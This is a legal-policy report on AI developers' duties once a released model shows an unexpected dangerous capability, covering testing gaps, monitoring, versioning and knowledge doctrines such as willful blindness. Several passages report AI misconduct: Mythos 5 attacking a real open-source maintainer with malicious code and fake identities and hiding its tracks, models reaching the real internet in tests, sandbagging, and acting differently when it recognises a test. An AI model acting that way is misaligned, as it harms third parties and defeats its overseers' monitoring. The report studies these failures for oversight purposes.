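# When a developer's discovery of an unexpected capability creates a duty to act

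## What an unexpected capability is and why it raises a legal question

An unexpected capability is something a released AI model can do that its developer neither expected nor found in testing before release. Companies that build large models test them for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers. The results help them decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to use. Sometimes the tests miss an ability, and someone finds it weeks or months later, when customers already depend on the model.

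Before a developer discovers an unexpected capability, it can say that it tested the product and saw no problem. Afterwards, it has information about a possible danger in a product it is still distributing, which can have consequences under product liability law, the newer AI statutes and, in extreme cases, criminal law. Judges and legislators made most of the older rules with cars, drugs and machinery in mind, and how well those rules apply to AI depends a good deal on what the developer has discovered.

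### Capability, propensity, vulnerability, incident

A capability is what a system can do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, distinguish it from a propensity, which is what the system tends to do. A model that could write a convincing fraudulent email has that capability even if it never writes one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. A failed test is therefore only weak evidence that the capability is absent.

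The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) takes the same view. Developers of general-purpose models may sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model so that evaluators can measure the full range of abilities "that can likely be attained". It also treats a model with different tools attached as a version of the same model, which makes it hard for a signatory to argue that a dangerous ability belongs only to the tools.

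Propensity findings can look like capability findings, but they concern what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. This difference in frequency does not settle whether the earlier models could have done the same. Propensities also have to be measured differently. In the method that Romero and colleagues use, a system succeeds on a test item when its level of a trait such as risk aversion falls within a certain band, so a higher level is not always better, whereas with skill it is. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that evaluators have concentrated on capabilities and have lacked a proper formal model for propensities. The distinction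 matters here because a developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests but leave intact the underlying ability, which is what a determined attacker cares about.

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit and the program's maintainers can patch. A capability usually comes from a model's training rather than a faulty line of code. It may be hard to separate from what customers pay for, and the same skill at finding security holes can help both attackers and defenders. A trick that gets around a model's refusals is closer to a vulnerability, since the developer can try to block it. Capabilities and vulnerabilities are easy to confuse when the capability is skill at finding vulnerabilities. In that case, the flaws are in other people's software, and patching them doesn't change what the model can do.

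A misuse incident is harm that someone has already caused by using the model. The EU code has a separate term, near miss, for a situation in which a serious incident could have occurred but did not. The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in one. A company that has found a capability but no resulting harm therefore has nothing to report under that reporting measure.

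### Why release tests miss capabilities

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) attributes danger after release mainly to risks that testing failed to identify and risks that arise because someone later improves what the model can do. The first kind often results from weak elicitation, meaning that testers did not draw out capabilities the model already had.

Computing budget is the best-measured part of this. Testers cap the number of tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes, that a model may use on a task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) estimated the length of cybersecurity task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate for the most advanced models from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI points out that a score still rising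 when the budget runs out is a lower bound. The extra computing can also be inexpensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), about 8% of the tasks were solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens, and an average run at the higher cap cost around $10.

Larger inference budgets do not improve results on every task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that they added about 12 percentage points on a set of research-level mathematics problems and almost nothing on a set of medical conversations. In cybersecurity, AISI reports that extra budget rarely changed the result until models from November 2025 onward. A test that was reasonable in early 2025 could therefore be inadequate a year later, which bears on whether a developer took proper care.

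Measured capability also depends on the software around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold. This code gives the model its tools, manages its memory and controls when it tries again. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of a set of programming tasks in one harness and 55.4% in another. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim with no account of the test setup is really a claim about the setup.

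A new harness can also make a model perform worse. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), a security harness cut the share of known flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model returned no finding at all, while a different harness raised the share for Claude Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also reports that the direction of the effect depends on the model. So a developer cannot predict how each new tool will affect its product, or assume that an outsider's surprising result with one model applies to another.

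Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples, can change a model after its original tests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which models fine-tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, but scored about the same on standard benchmarks. This is a change in behavior more than in skill, but it shows that the usual tests can miss changes. Some developers have promised to plan for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to use fine-tuning, tools and multi-agent setups in its tests, with effort scaled to the resources of likely misusers. The assessors criticized the company for not specifying what it assumed those resources to be.

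Finally, users try more things than testers do, for as long as the model is available, and they need not be experts. On two simulated network attacks, AISI found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. Models may also underperform during evaluation, which more testing of the same kind would not fix. Bengio and colleagues report that this has sometimes happened in experiments.

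### A documented case

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, is far behind the best models of late 2026, but assessments of it by both OpenAI and an outside firm are on record. OpenAI reported in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that the main version solved none of the company's simulated network break-ins unaided and performed about as well as an earlier model, o3. The outside firm, Pattern Labs, found an improvement over o3. GPT-5 solved 17 of the firm's 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and the firm concluded that the model would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

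Within days of GPT-5's launch, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* how the model performed in their company's automated security-testing platform. The pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark was 79%, compared with 55% for the company's previous combination of models. The GPT-5 version also broke into nearly twice as many live targets in the same time.

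XBOW sells the platform, so it had a reason to advertise the result. It also compared GPT-5 with other models inside its own system, on its own tasks, so the jump from 55% to 79% does not measure how far OpenAI's tests fell short. The comparison with o3 is more telling, because XBOW had got little out of that model. GPT-5 and o3 looked alike in OpenAI's tests but performed differently once they had better tools. OpenAI had warned in the card that its results were probably lower bounds, because better scaffolding could raise them substantially. A lawyer could cite that sentence as fair warning to the public or as proof that the company foresaw the gap.

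More recently, in *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, the security engineer Niels Provos described a workflow that found previously unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. It ran on models that anyone could already buy or download. One of them, the open-weight GLM 5.1, found an eighteen-year-old flaw in a common software library. An investigation cost roughly $30 to $150. Provos steered some of the work by hand, though, and the first thing to check in any report of this kind is how much a human contributed. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that small, cheap models had recovered much of the analysis for which Anthropic's restricted Mythos model was famous. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objected that the small models had been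 told which code to look at and what to look for.

### Hosted and open-weight release

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, and customers use it through an interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, for anyone to download. Many companies offer both kinds of model.

A developer that hosts its model can watch how people use it and respond with anything from blocking one customer to shutting the model down. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that raises its hourly limit on requests because users asked for it. Autonomous agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour become practical, and some people use them for sabotage and theft of trade secrets. Because the company can reverse the change that made this misuse possible, it restores the old limit for everyone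 except pre-approved customers such as emergency services.

Nobody can do this with downloaded copies. O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their proposals because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable, and Tech Policy Press (2024) describes the developer's tools for such models as minimal or non-existent. Bengio and colleagues add that misuse is harder to prevent and to trace. The price of hardware limits who can exploit a large open-weight model, but the developer does not set that price. Provos, for example, ran GLM 5.1 on the servers of its developer, Z.AI, because the smaller model tested as a local alternative could not do the work.

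Once a developer has released a model's weights openly, no legal rule can make it retrieve the copies on other people's computers. If it later discovers an unexpected capability, any duty to act must therefore consist mostly of warning people and ending further distribution, which makes the original decision to release the weights the most important one.

### A hypothetical case and four questions

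Suppose that a developer sells access to a model through an interface and has also released it as open weights. Before release, its staff tested how often the model could find exploitable flaws in software, and the rates were low. Ten weeks later, an independent tester reports to an employee on the developer's safety team that, with a new tool setup, the model finds such flaws far more often than it did in those tests. The developer has not yet repeated the tester's work, and nobody has reported an attack. Customers use the hosted version every day, and an unknown number of people have copies of the weights.

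"They knew and they kept selling it" would be the natural accusation if harm followed. It runs together four questions that have different answers.

One employee has an unconfirmed report of the capability, so it is unclear whether the company knows about it. Results with new harnesses vary enough that the report might be wrong, or the result might depend on help the tester unknowingly gave. Lawyers distinguish several states of mind between ignorance and certainty, and the company could be in any of them, depending on who reads the report and what they do next.

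One question is whether the company must tell anyone, such as customers, regulators, other developers or the people who maintain the software at risk. A duty to tell can arise even if the company is not at fault, but attackers could learn the method from a careless announcement.

Whether the developer must change or withdraw the product depends on how large the danger is, what users would lose, and how widely the model has spread. Defenders want this capability too, and Provos argues for giving them such tools. *Recital 110* of the AI Act, in the text published by the European Commission, describes systemic risk as increasing with both a model's capabilities and its reach. The answer may also differ between the two forms of release, since the developer can restrict the hosted version the same day but can do very little about the copies.

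Whether the developer is culpable for continuing to distribute the model depends on its state of mind while it did so, and the answer can differ from the answers on the issues above. A developer might miss a reporting deadline through a clerical error and be guilty of nothing worse. Another might file every report on time but keep offering the weights for download after its own engineers confirmed the tester's result and its managers decided not to act on it.

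## How capabilities come to light after release

A developer may learn what its released model can do from its own logs, from repeating a test, or from an outside tester, a government laboratory or a victim. These sources reveal different things and leave different records. An outside tester's email has a date and a recipient, but a log of an alarming event can sit on the company's servers for months before anyone reads it.

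### Logs, classifiers and investigations

The developer of a hosted model receives every prompt and generates every answer, including any commands the model sends to its tools. A classifier, usually a smaller model trained to recognize prohibited content, scores this traffic as it passes. If the score is high, the system can block the answer or send the exchange to a person for review. The developer may also run slower, more thorough checks on stored transcripts. This monitoring produces a list of suspicious exchanges and accounts.

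Misuse classifiers look for kinds of misuse that somebody has described in advance, so they are poorly suited to finding a capability that nobody expected. A security firm that uses a model to break into its clients' systems with their consent breaks no rule, so a classifier may not flag the activity even if the model is surprisingly good at it. The firm also runs the harness on its own computers, so the developer may see the commands without learning whether the break-in worked.

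Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also miss misconduct when the reasoning contains a justification for it, even an invalid one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier incident in Anthropic's testing, where the company's offline monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct for this reason.

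A search of stored records can also miss incidents because it leaves out some of the records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and in July reported three incidents of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. That scan missed a set of transcripts that staff came across in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluation group. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It filtered these for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the same four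 incidents and no others as severe.

The search covered only records of tests and training, so it provides no evidence of how customers used the models. It did uncover conduct that the company had not noticed when the tests ran. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but this was false because of a configuration error. About seven months passed between the January incident and its discovery.

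Threat-intelligence investigations start from a lead, such as a banned account, a sample of malicious software or a tip from another company. Investigators pull the account's history, look for linked accounts and reconstruct what their users were doing. Bengio and colleagues rely on AI companies' security analyses when they report that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. These investigations miss careful attackers who attract no attention. The prompts also don't show how much a skilled attacker could have done unaided, so an investigation is better evidence of how people use a model than of how much the model helps them.

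### Repeat tests and the promises behind them

A developer can retest a released model after changing something such as the computing budget, the harness or the difficulty of the tasks, and compare the new score with the old one. This is the most direct evidence of an unexpected capability, provided that the model itself is the same. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes a case where the model had changed. About a month after Mythos Preview launched, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model). The newer checkpoint completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. These results leave open whether the version launched a month earlier could have done the same.

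Companies set out in their safety frameworks when they will test and what they will do with the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from aviation and nuclear power, and gave a supporting quotation and reasoning for each score. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The median was 21% for risk treatment, the group of criteria that includes continuous monitoring. A company that adopted the best practice in the industry would have scored 54% on that group.

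Companies scored lowest on the measures most relevant to this report. Most scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It was also often unclear who would decide what to do about a bad result. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, though Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25%.

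The SaferAI team scored what companies had promised in writing, so its scores could miss monthly retesting that a company does without having promised it. The team also found revisions that had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Without change logs, an outsider can't easily tell whether a revision is a sensible adjustment or a retreat from a commitment. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" leave many of the important decisions to the company.

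### Outside researchers, users and victims

Outside researchers bring tools and tasks that the developer didn't think of, as XBOW did with GPT-5. They usually produce a demonstration, which they may publish or send to the developer. They can't see how the developer trained the model or what it found in its own tests, and its contract terms may discourage them from testing the model themselves. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that six of nine model providers either restrict benchmarking outright or prohibit competitive uses in language broad enough to cover it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause prohibiting competitive uses, and press reports listed benchmarking among the reasons.

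Bounty schemes pay outsiders for reports that fit a published description, typically reports of ways around a model's safeguards. They may not cover the discovery that a model is better at a task than its developer believed, because the person who found this hasn't bypassed a safeguard. How a researcher should report such a finding privately is a separate problem, which the software industry has worked on for decades.

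Users and victims can supply evidence of actual harm, which no laboratory test provides. But victims usually cannot tell whether the perpetrator used a model, let alone which one, because the target of a fraud sees an email and the owner of a hacked server sees damaged files. They are more likely to complain to the police, a bank or a software supplier than to an AI company. A complaint that reaches the developer may describe the damage in detail but contain no useful information about the model's part in it.

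### The UK institute's test of Mythos 5

Government institutes can test models under conditions that ordinary researchers can't obtain. AISI, for example, can switch off the classifiers that developers put around their models. In July 2026 it ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all, to compare the networks. It switched the classifiers off for these runs and left internet access on so that the models could download tools.

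According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security staff noticed on July 28 that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They stopped every run within an hour. A review found 19 actions against real people and organizations across 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

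AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe that it couldn't solve the task by the intended route, but similar behavior occurred in runs with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't previously thought this necessary. The behavior began on July 25. The alert came from AISI's general network monitoring, which caught the traffic only after the fact, rather than from anyone the model had targeted. AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar conduct, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

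Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of its 43 runs and affected real people. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company as calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI discovered the behavior, so Anthropic learned about it from an outsider.

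AISI mainly discovered a propensity. The surprise was that the model tried to attack the open-source project. The attack failed, so it is poor evidence that the model could carry one out. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this propensity by returning to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary that served as the model's memory, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it could harm no one. After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

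The release tests had shown little sign of this. In the document released with Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's behavior in tests as roughly comparable to that of another of its models, Opus 4.8. The comparison may have been fair, because Opus 4.8 also attacked in many of the AISI simulations after stating that an attack would hurt real people. But because the two models shared this problem, comparing them revealed little about it.

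The episode also provides some evidence about capability. Mythos 5 researched its targets, used several false identities and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. AISI hadn't anticipated conduct of that extent and severity. It stresses that the configuration it tested is not on sale, but the difference between that configuration and what customers can use is smaller for some customers than for others. iTnews reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, for defensive security work, and without the classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5.

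Newer models do better in later tests, but it is hard to say why. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, compared with roughly 80% with Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models have improved through training or have become better at recognizing a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think recognition may explain part of the improvement in one of them, Opus 5.5. If so, a repeat test can overstate how much a model's behavior has improved. A more basic weakness, which the eWeek headline points to, is that an institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it.

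### Matching a finding to a version

A developer that receives an outsider's report has to work out which version of the model the report is about, because providers often change a hosted model after release and can do so without changing its name. Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it affects what users see and the provider doesn't publicly tie it to a named version and a date. This includes changes that leave the model's weights alone, such as a new safety filter or a larger computing budget.

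To measure how much providers disclose, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models on 29 questions. The questions cover version names, change logs, the match between chatbot and programming interface, retirement of old models, the link between safety tests and versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. The average score was 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Anthropic scored 20 and Google 18. Cohere scored 22 despite coming last in the SaferAI assessment, which shows that a company can document its versions well and still promise little about managing risk.

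Providers did well on publishing information and badly on connecting it to the product:

| What the provider offers | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to select a fixed version | 5 |
| A central list of which version each general name points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
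| A way for outsiders to match the served model to the evaluated one | 0 |

Anthropic partly identifies which versions of Claude Opus 4.7 produced its published results. It states that it ran its evaluations on the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 uses general names for the systems it tested and doesn't specify which of the dated versions customers can select produced each result. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

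Companies that host other developers' models add to the confusion. The study also scored seven of these hosts on four criteria. Six met three, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect how the model behaves. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's service listed it for another 143 days.

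In Abraham and Bucknall's study, one person did the scoring, although a co-author then audited the evidence. They used only public documents and ordinary customer access, so a zero means that an outsider can't verify something, not that the company keeps no records. Most companies presumably know what they are serving. The missing link is technically possible, since the host Replicate already labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, which lets a tester confirm later that nothing has changed.

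This matters for deciding what a developer knew, because its knowledge applies to a particular version. If the tester in the hypothetical case reports a dangerous result, the company can reply that it came from a version it has since replaced, or from another company's server with different filters, and the tester has no way to check. The problem can also hurt the developer. Its statement that tests found nothing may be true of the version it tested in March but irrelevant to the one it was serving in June. If it made the change without announcing it, it will struggle to show outsiders when the capability appeared.

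Rules that call for new tests after a "material" or "substantial" change don't help much, since they seldom say how large a change must be. Abraham and Bucknall propose more specific triggers. A new dangerous capability, or a jump in benchmark scores past a set threshold, would require a full re-evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation, and companies would have to disclose a change to a component, such as a filter or the computing budget, within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations and acknowledge that companies could tune a model to the reference tests while its other behavior drifts.

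### Why discovery tends to come late

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, use a simple mathematical model to show how testing falls behind. They place danger on a single scale. The true danger of an AI system is y, and the testers' estimate is the highest level that any of their tests has detected, so it can be too low but never too high. A function r(u) describes how sensitive the tests are at each level u. The probability that testers detect nothing between some level a and the true level y is

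exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from a to y.

The exponent is the total sensitivity of all the tests that could have caught the danger in that stretch. If sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate is too low by about 1/k on average, so doubling the sensitivity halves the error.

Suppose that danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, that the level a government worries about is 5, and that the sensitivity of the tests, k, is 0.5. By the time systems reach level 10, the chance that testers have still not noticed them passing level 5 is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. If danger rises by one level per period, testers who do notice are 1.5 periods late on average. Tests four times as sensitive reduce the delay to half a period. Now suppose that nobody has paid for harder tests, and sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing rises to exp(−0.9), or about 40%.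 If the level the government worries about is itself above 6, the chance can exceed 80%.

In the simulation by Bova and colleagues, competition to release first is enough to produce this drop, though developers may have other reasons to avoid testing. Companies pay for many tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for releasing early increase. The early tests keep estimates accurate for a while, which may persuade people that they understand the danger. Then the systems outgrow the tests, and the estimates abruptly become less accurate.

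Bova and colleagues doubt that release leads to quick corrections before some concrete hazard appears, even though many more people can then test the model and they have no launch date to meet. The specialist teams are already preparing for the next model, and companies that compete on looking safe have reason to favor tests of risks that shrink as models improve. Staff near a deadline can also put their effort into explaining away early warnings as false positives. XBOW's quick result with GPT-5 is a counterexample, but XBOW already had a benchmark ready.

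The numbers in the model are illustrative. Real dangers don't lie on one scale, real tests produce false alarms, and Bova and colleagues concede that the sensitivity of actual evaluations is hard to infer. The model explains why estimates tend to be too low and too late, but a court can't use it to determine how late a particular company should have been.

### What silence is worth

The developer of an open-weight model receives no logs from people who download and run the weights, and if a hosting company runs them, the logs belong to that company. To learn of new capabilities, the developer therefore depends on its own repeat tests and on what other people choose to tell it.

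Even with a hosted model, the developer can't read everything. Logs contain medical questions, legal documents and companies' source code, and privacy law and customer contracts limit who may look at them and how long the developer may keep them. Some business customers insist that it keep none. Automated scanning is less intrusive than staff reading conversations, but it tends to miss the unexpected. Deleting logs can also prevent later discoveries. Anthropic could discover a January incident in August because it still had the transcripts.

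A lack of reported harm is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent. As a rough estimate from the formula above, where sensitivity is 0.1 across four levels of danger, testers find nothing about two-thirds of the time even though the danger is there. In the hypothetical case, ten weeks have passed without a reported attack. That would be mildly reassuring about the hosted model if skilled people had been trying it with good tools and knew where to send their results. It is hardly reassuring about the downloaded copies, because the developer cannot see who uses them, and victims may not know that a model was involved.

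## When a company counts as knowing

Once a developer receives a tester's email reporting an unexpected capability, it can no longer claim that nobody told it, but it still may not know, in the legal sense, what its model can do. Each statute or court-made rule requires a particular mental state, so the same email can support a civil penalty under one law but fall far short of supporting a conviction under another.

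| Mental state | Test | A setting where it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive knowledge | A reasonable party taking due care would have known | Civil penalties under the Consumer Product Safety Act |
| Recklessness | Going ahead despite a serious and unjustified risk. In civil law the risk can be known or merely obvious; in criminal law the defendant must be aware of it | "Willful" violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act |
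| Willful blindness | Believing that a fact is highly probable and taking deliberate action to avoid learning it | Inducing others to infringe a patent, and many federal crimes that require knowledge |
| Actual knowledge | Real awareness of the fact | Any rule that requires knowledge of a fact |

Under some laws, a company can act "knowingly" without actual knowledge, because they define the word more broadly than ordinary usage does. In the govinfo text of the Consumer Product Safety Act, "knowingly" covers actual knowledge and whatever a reasonable person would have learned by taking due care. The False Claims Act, which punishes false claims for government money, defines the word to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not ordinary negligence. A current commerce regulation, eCFR's *§ 231.106 Knowingly*, includes awareness of a high probability that something is true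 or will happen.

Whether a company counts as knowing also depends on what it is supposed to know. A developer may know that a report exists, that the capability is real, that it is dangerous, or that the law forbids what the company is doing, and proving one of these does not prove the next.

### "Willful" in civil and criminal law

The Supreme Court's *Safeco Insurance Co. of America et al. v. Burr et al* (2007) concerned the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires insurers to notify customers when a credit report leads to a higher price. A customer can recover actual losses for a negligent violation, but for a willful one can instead claim $100 to $1,000, and possibly punitive damages. The Court held that reckless disregard of the Act is enough to make a violation willful, rejecting two insurers' argument that a company must know it is violating the Act.

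The Court still ruled for Safeco. It judged recklessness objectively, by asking whether the company had run a much greater risk of breaking the law than a merely careless reading would have involved. Safeco had misread the Act, but its reading was reasonable because the wording was unclear, no federal appeals court had ruled on it, and regulators had given no authoritative guidance. A violation based on a reasonable reading was not willful, even if there was evidence of bad faith.

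That defense could help AI developers, because courts have had little time to interpret the new AI statutes. But it covers only mistakes about what the law requires, so a developer that understands its duty and misjudges what its model can do can't use the statute's vagueness as an excuse.

In a criminal statute, "willfully" usually makes the prosecutor's job harder. The Supreme Court noted in *Safeco* that it had consistently required proof that a criminal defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. In *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (Bownes, 1987), for example, a federal appeals court applied the law on reporting large cash transactions, under which prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew about the reporting requirement and specifically intended to violate it. An insurer, however, can willfully violate the credit-reporting law without realizing it.

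The boundary between civil and criminal willfulness was less clear in 1987 than it appears from *Safeco*. Bownes also approved an instruction that let the jury find willfulness in "flagrant organizational indifference" to the reporting duty, relying on cases that gave the word one meaning in civil and criminal law. After *Safeco* distinguished the two, a prosecutor with evidence only of indifference would have a harder argument.

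The Consumer Product Safety Act once set a much lower standard of knowledge for civil penalties than for criminal convictions. A company could face civil penalties if it did not know but should have. Until Congress rewrote the criminal provision in 2008, according to the notes on govinfo, a conviction required a knowing and willful violation after the company had received a notice of noncompliance.

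### Willful blindness and the deep fryer

Under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts can treat someone who deliberately avoided learning a fact as having known it. O'Toole (2011), in *Patently Unusual*, traces the modern American doctrine to a 1976 drug case. A man offered Charles Jewell marijuana, then offered him $100 to drive a car from Mexico into the United States. Jewell accepted, and the car contained 100 pounds of marijuana. He said he hadn't known it was there, but an appeals court upheld an instruction that jurors could convict him if he had blinded himself to the high probability that it was.

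The leading decision is the Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). The French company SEB held a U.S. patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no U.S. patent markings, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired an attorney to check whether it could sell its fryer, but didn't tell him about the copying. The attorney failed to find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the fryer. Pentalpha began selling to Sunbeam the same month.

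SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998, and Sunbeam told Pentalpha about the lawsuit in April. Pentalpha then sold fryers to two more retailers. When SEB sued Pentalpha for encouraging its customers to infringe the patent, Pentalpha replied that it hadn't known of any patent before April.

The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that this kind of liability requires knowledge and that willful blindness satisfies the requirement. To be willfully blind, a defendant must believe a fact is highly likely to be true and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. The evidence met both parts of the test. Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many U.S. patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually lack U.S. patent markings. The Court could see no reason for withholding information from the attorney except to create "plausible deniability".

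The lower court had applied a less demanding test, upholding the verdict because Pentalpha showed "deliberate indifference" to a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court rejected that test because knowing of a risk is weaker than believing that something is highly probable, and because a person can be indifferent without making any effort to avoid the truth. Every large AI developer knows that release tests sometimes miss capabilities, and therefore knows of a risk that its model can do more than the tests found. That general awareness falls far short of a belief that a particular model very probably has a particular dangerous ability.

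Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, writing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not extend a statute by analogy. He argued that someone can think it highly probable that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it doesn't. He also doubted that deliberate ignorance is always as blameworthy as knowledge, giving the example of a defense lawyer who avoids finding out whether a client is lying. Finally, he objected that the Court appeared to endorse the doctrine for all federal crimes involving knowledge, even though this was a civil case and criminal defense lawyers had submitted no arguments.

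A developer would not necessarily fare better under Kennedy's approach. He thought that juries could often infer actual knowledge from the same facts, because the law does not always require certainty for a belief to count as knowledge. Evidence about a model's capabilities is nearly always probabilistic, but a jury could still decide that a developer with strong evidence already knew, even if the developer had declined to confirm it.

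### Whether declining to test is a deliberate action

A developer might receive a credible report and never repeat the tester's work. *Global-Tech* does not settle whether that omission counts as a deliberate action, because Pentalpha did act. It commissioned a legal study and withheld the fact that would have made the study useful.

There is support for treating a decision not to test as a deliberate act. In a footnote showing that the appeals courts broadly agreed on the two requirements for willful blindness, the Supreme Court quoted a decision that treated ignorance as deliberate when a defendant had facts suggesting that a crime was particularly likely and "intentionally failed to investigate" them. In the Bank of New England case, Judge Bownes thought a jury could find flagrant indifference in the staff's failure even to ask whether suspicious withdrawals were reportable. Companies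 also plan their testing, so if a manager reads the report and then removes the relevant test from the schedule, it is artificial to call the missing test an omission.

On the other side, the Court faulted the lower court's test because it did not require "active efforts" to avoid knowledge. If doing nothing counted as an active effort, the second requirement would add very little to the indifference the Court had just rejected. The quotation in the footnote also comes from a list of cases that describe the doctrine in different ways, some looser than the test the Court announced.

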